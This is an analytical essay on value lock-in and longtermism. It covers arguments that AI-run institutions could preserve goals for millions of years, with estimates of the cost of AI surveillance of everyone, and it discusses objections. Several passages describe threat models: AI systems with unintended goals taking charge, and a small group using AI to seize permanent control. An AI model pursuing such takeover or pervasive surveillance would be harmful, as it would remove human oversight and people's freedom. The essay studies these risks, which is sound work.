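Ending death would not be enough. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, so their argument has three more steps.

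First, the institution has to preserve its goals. Writing preserves them badly. For example, nobody can ask the Bible's writers about technology they never imagined. An institution could instead store whole minds, such as AI systems that had spent years learning what the founders wanted. It would keep many copies and follow the majority. If each of 11 copies independently has a 1% chance of damage, the chance that most of them are damaged is less than one in two billion. But adding copies doesn't help if they all share a flaw.

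Second, the AI systems have to stay loyal while they learn about a changing world. The institution could reset them often to an earlier state. For a difficult decision, it could run several copies of the original systems, give them the facts in different orders and compare their answers. MacAskill likens this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. If some argument still changed the systems' goals, the institution could keep them from considering it, or even halt philosophical and technological progress altogether.

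Third, nobody else must be able to overthrow the institution. It could assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's income. But Finnveden and colleagues report that the price of computing has fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the cost would fall to $7 trillion within 8 to 26 years. They also think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

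### What the claim assumes

The argument requires people to learn how to give AI systems reliable goals, which nobody can yet do. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution would face an easier problem than today's companies, because it could use AI no more capable than people, test it slowly and ban competitors. They also expect that if people never solve the problem, AI systems with unintended goals will end up in charge, so history wouldn't continue as usual.

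They are less sure about loyalty than about the other two steps, because they can't rule out every way that goals might drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could achieve it by giving up growth and research. But an institution that did this while it still had rivals would fall behind. So the claim they are most confident in assumes that one power already controls the world.

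The economist Robin Hanson objects, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, and software doesn't age, yet all of them change. This is a good objection to relying on immortality alone, but it is weaker against an institution that can compare its current systems with the originals, which no firm or nation has ever been able to do. Hanson also doubts that one power would take over, because that would require AI to improve more suddenly than he finds plausible. He adds that even a dominant power would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, though its values could still last until then.

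Somebody must also want to build such an institution. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, it has a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years. But people alive today have much more influence over the result if society enters a stable state soon.

### Why it might happen this century

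In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), part of a series of essays on improving futures in which humanity survives, MacAskill looks for effects that could easily not happen, should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and should change the future's expected value in a foreseeable direction. He expects such effects fairly soon. They don't require any particular regime to survive. For example, if one country comes to dominate the world after AGI, this could matter permanently even if its government later changes a great deal.

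MacAskill describes several other ways that values and institutions could become permanent. People who design their successors, whether AI systems or children, could choose what those successors value. People might also edit their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or politics. In space, the first division of territory could be permanent if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests that they might be, because they are far apart and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy what the attacker wants.

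He also argues that a short hold on power can grow into a permanent one, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, and then the 40 after that. Seventeen periods, each twice as long as the one before, add up to about 1.3 million years. If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each period, it has a 17% chance of surviving them all, but with a 50% chance each time, it has about one chance in 130,000. A government that faced a constant 1% risk every year would almost certainly fall within a thousand years. So his argument depends on whether each period of power makes the next one safer.

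MacAskill expects leaders to try to make their values permanent. Rulers have often persecuted people with rival beliefs, and AI could extend rulers' lives, giving them longer to enjoy power. If AI speeds up research dramatically, even a small lead could turn into dominance, and new weapons would give leaders a reason to build surveillance systems. He estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. This estimate is a personal judgement and isn't derived from a model.

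He also thinks human extinction is less final than it looks. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would build a civilisation at more than 50%. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of space at about 50%. If both chances are 50%, there is a 25% chance that the region would stay empty. If those other civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction is worth 75% less than it first appears.

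Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, isn't sure that this justifies moving effort away from extinction. She notes that new technology has often upset the balance of power, and AI would bring new technology unusually fast. MacAskill replied in the comments that there is less than a 1% chance that an event before 2100 will prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars. He puts the chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation above 50%. He admits that the second figure falls if the change has to be predictable, though he thinks it stays well above the first. The drop could be very large, because predicting whether a change will be good is the hardest part.

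### Whether AI could end the time of perils

Lock-in could also weaken Thorstad's objection that another catastrophe may soon follow the one we prevent. A dominant AI-run institution could stop anyone from building weapons capable of ending civilisation. If it removed every danger that people create, only natural risks would remain, and total risk would fall to the very low level that the time of perils hypothesis requires. Finnveden and colleagues think an AI civilisation would be less vulnerable even to natural risks, because diseases couldn't infect it and it could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid blocked the sun.

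However, they point out that such a civilisation wouldn't need people for anything. Even if it were very safe, the people living under it might not be. Humanity would also have to survive the development of AGI, which many longtermists consider the greatest danger of the century. If several hostile powers had AGI and none could dominate, the dangerous period might last longer than without AI.

Ben Millwood, commenting on Hutchinson's post, connects the time of perils hypothesis to lock-in. People who expect the risk of extinction to fall permanently usually say that humanity will spread through space and become hard to destroy. But spreading through space could protect ideas and social structures in the same way. Millwood accepts that someone could still think survival is a special case. Even so, a longtermist who relies on the hypothesis needs a particular reason to dismiss lock-in, whereas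 Thorstad can consistently doubt both.

### Earlier attempts to make values last

A few past attempts to make values permanent partly succeeded. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. In England, by contrast, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later.

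Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, discuss MacAskill's claim that values are often flexible at first and rigid later. How Christians would regard infanticide may have been an open question for a time, but their view then stayed fixed for well over a thousand years. This gives MacAskill a better example of foreseeable influence than the plough, because the Christians who first argued against infanticide presumably hoped that later believers would agree with them.

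The US Constitution has preserved some of its framers' liberal values for more than two centuries. MacAskill suggests that these values could last far longer if the United States builds advanced AI first and designs AI-run institutions around them. But the Constitution also protected slavery until 1865, and it has lasted partly because Americans could amend it. An AI that enforced the original text would have preserved the protections for slavery along with the liberal values.

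These are famous cases, and nobody has counted how many attempts to make values permanent failed. They show that some norms can survive for many centuries without AI, but they are little evidence of whether AI could preserve one for a million years.

### A shift of 0.1 percentage points

The value of bringing about a better system depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a population of ten billion will live under one of two systems for the next million years. The better system gives each person the equivalent of an extra 5% of a healthy year every year, or 500 million life-years a year in total. A campaign that raises the chance of the better system by 0.1 percentage points therefore gains an expected 500,000 life-years a year for as long as the difference between the systems lasts.

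Now suppose there is some chance each year that the difference disappears for good, because later events lead to the same result under either system. The last column shows what the same benefit would cost at $100 per life-year, the price of the health grant Tarsney considered.

| Yearly chance that the difference disappears | Expected life-years gained | Share gained after the first century | Cost of the same benefit through health programmes |
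|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 billion | 99.99% | $50 trillion |
| 0.01% | 5 billion | 99% | $500 billion |
| 0.1% | 500 million | 90% | $50 billion |
| 1% | 50 million | 37% | $5 billion |

A 1% yearly chance makes the campaign 10,000 times less valuable. It could still be a good use of money if a shift of 0.1 percentage points costs less than $5 billion. But most of the benefit would come within a century, so the campaign wouldn't be a swamping option.

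Someone unsure which row is right might assign complete permanence a probability of one in 10,000. That possibility alone contributes 50 million life-years, as much as the whole bottom row.

### Knowing which outcome is better

The table applies only if the campaigners support the right system. If they are as likely to be wrong as right, and would do as much harm if wrong as good if right, the expected benefit is zero, however long the result lasts. If, like Lola with geoengineering, they can't say whether their probability of being right is above or below 50%, a longer-lasting result only widens the range of possible gains and losses. Permanence therefore makes the campaign more valuable only for people who have some idea which system is better.

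MacAskill replies that many longtermists already make such judgements. He expects that after an AI takeover, the AI systems would keep building a civilisation, and he thinks humans would probably survive too. Preventing a takeover would then mostly determine who controls the future, so the long-term case for it can't rest only on some civilisation being better than none. He asks why longtermists who can judge an AI civilisation to be worse than a human one couldn't also compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

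This is a serious challenge to longtermists who fund AI safety but consider other long-term changes too hard to evaluate. They can reply that AI systems might have goals much further from ours than any human government's, which would make that comparison easier. MacAskill answers that human futures could also differ enormously in value. But even when two futures differ that much, it can be impossible to tell in advance which is better.

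MacAskill argues that a wonderful future is much more likely than a terrible one, because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept the point about motives but reply that harm is much easier to cause. Anyone with a car could drive into a crowd and kill many people today, but hardly anyone could save that many. Living things and societies depend on many parts working together, so damage to one part can bring down the whole. A terrible future could therefore result from mistakes, or from people pursuing small benefits for their own families and countries.

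They add, as MacAskill does, that the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest joy. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers an evolutionary explanation. An animal can lose everything in a few minutes by dying, but it can't gain nearly as much in that time, so evolution made pain stronger than pleasure. Future beings with a different origin might not have this imbalance. Persson and Savulescu's point about mistakes would still hold, and it suggests that institutions worth avoiding may be easier to identify than institutions worth making permanent.

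Their other objection is that longtermism itself is unlikely to become a lasting value. It would first have to become a leading ideal worldwide, and most people care much more about those close to them than about distant generations. They conclude that humanity needs moral enhancement, possibly by biological means. But a lasting institution could help future people even if nobody held longtermist ideals. A permanent ban on certain weapons, for example, requires only that governments fear those weapons. And if AI gave a small group control of the world, the group's values could last without ever becoming popular. This partly answers the objection, but it also means that selfish values could become permanent more easily than generous ones.

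### When preventing one danger creates another

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which small terrorist groups have gained weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would lower this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0, but it would be somewhat authoritarian and would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If survival without the government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. So the government shouldn't be formed, even though it would reduce the risk of extinction.

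This answer depends on how long the harm lasts. If later generations reform the government before it has affected a fifth of the future's value, the total loss is less than 1% and forming it is better. Forming it would also be better if the terrorists posed an extinction risk above 5%. The choice therefore requires estimating not only the risk of extinction but also the damage to society and the chance of repairing it.

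Attempts to prevent lock-in face a similar problem. MacAskill recognises a "lock-in paradox", in which people may need to make some institutions permanent, such as protections for free debate, to keep everything else open to change. Persson and Savulescu warn that a tolerant society may let intolerant groups grow strong enough to take over. Hanson warns, conversely, that any central power strong enough to limit competition between values could itself impose one set of values permanently. Both dangers are real, and neither argument shows which is greater.

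Some proposals in *Beyond Existential Risk* reduce this problem by keeping decisions temporary. Major treaties could expire unless countries renewed them, and governments could ban claims to resources in space for a limited time. These proposals don't require anyone to know yet which values are best. But letting a treaty expire is risky if it was preventing a war.

### Who could make a difference

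In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill grants that improving futures in which humanity survives is probably less tractable than ensuring survival. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he says that the case for this work "stands or falls" with the concrete actions people can take, which he has so far described only briefly. He argues for funding it partly because it is neglected. In his reply to Hutchinson, he guesses that effective altruists and AI safety groups put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into work against using AI to concentrate power.

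If he is right about lock-in, longtermism could apply to more than donors' decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that whether today's most powerful countries remain democratic might have permanent effects. Suppose a vote has one chance in ten million of deciding an election, and the result changes the better system's chance of prevailing by 0.1 percentage points. For a voter who knows which side is better, the vote is worth 50,000 life-years if the effect is permanent, but only 5 if the effect has a 1% chance of disappearing each year. She has good reason to vote in both cases, but in the second, most of that reason comes from the effect over the next hundred years.
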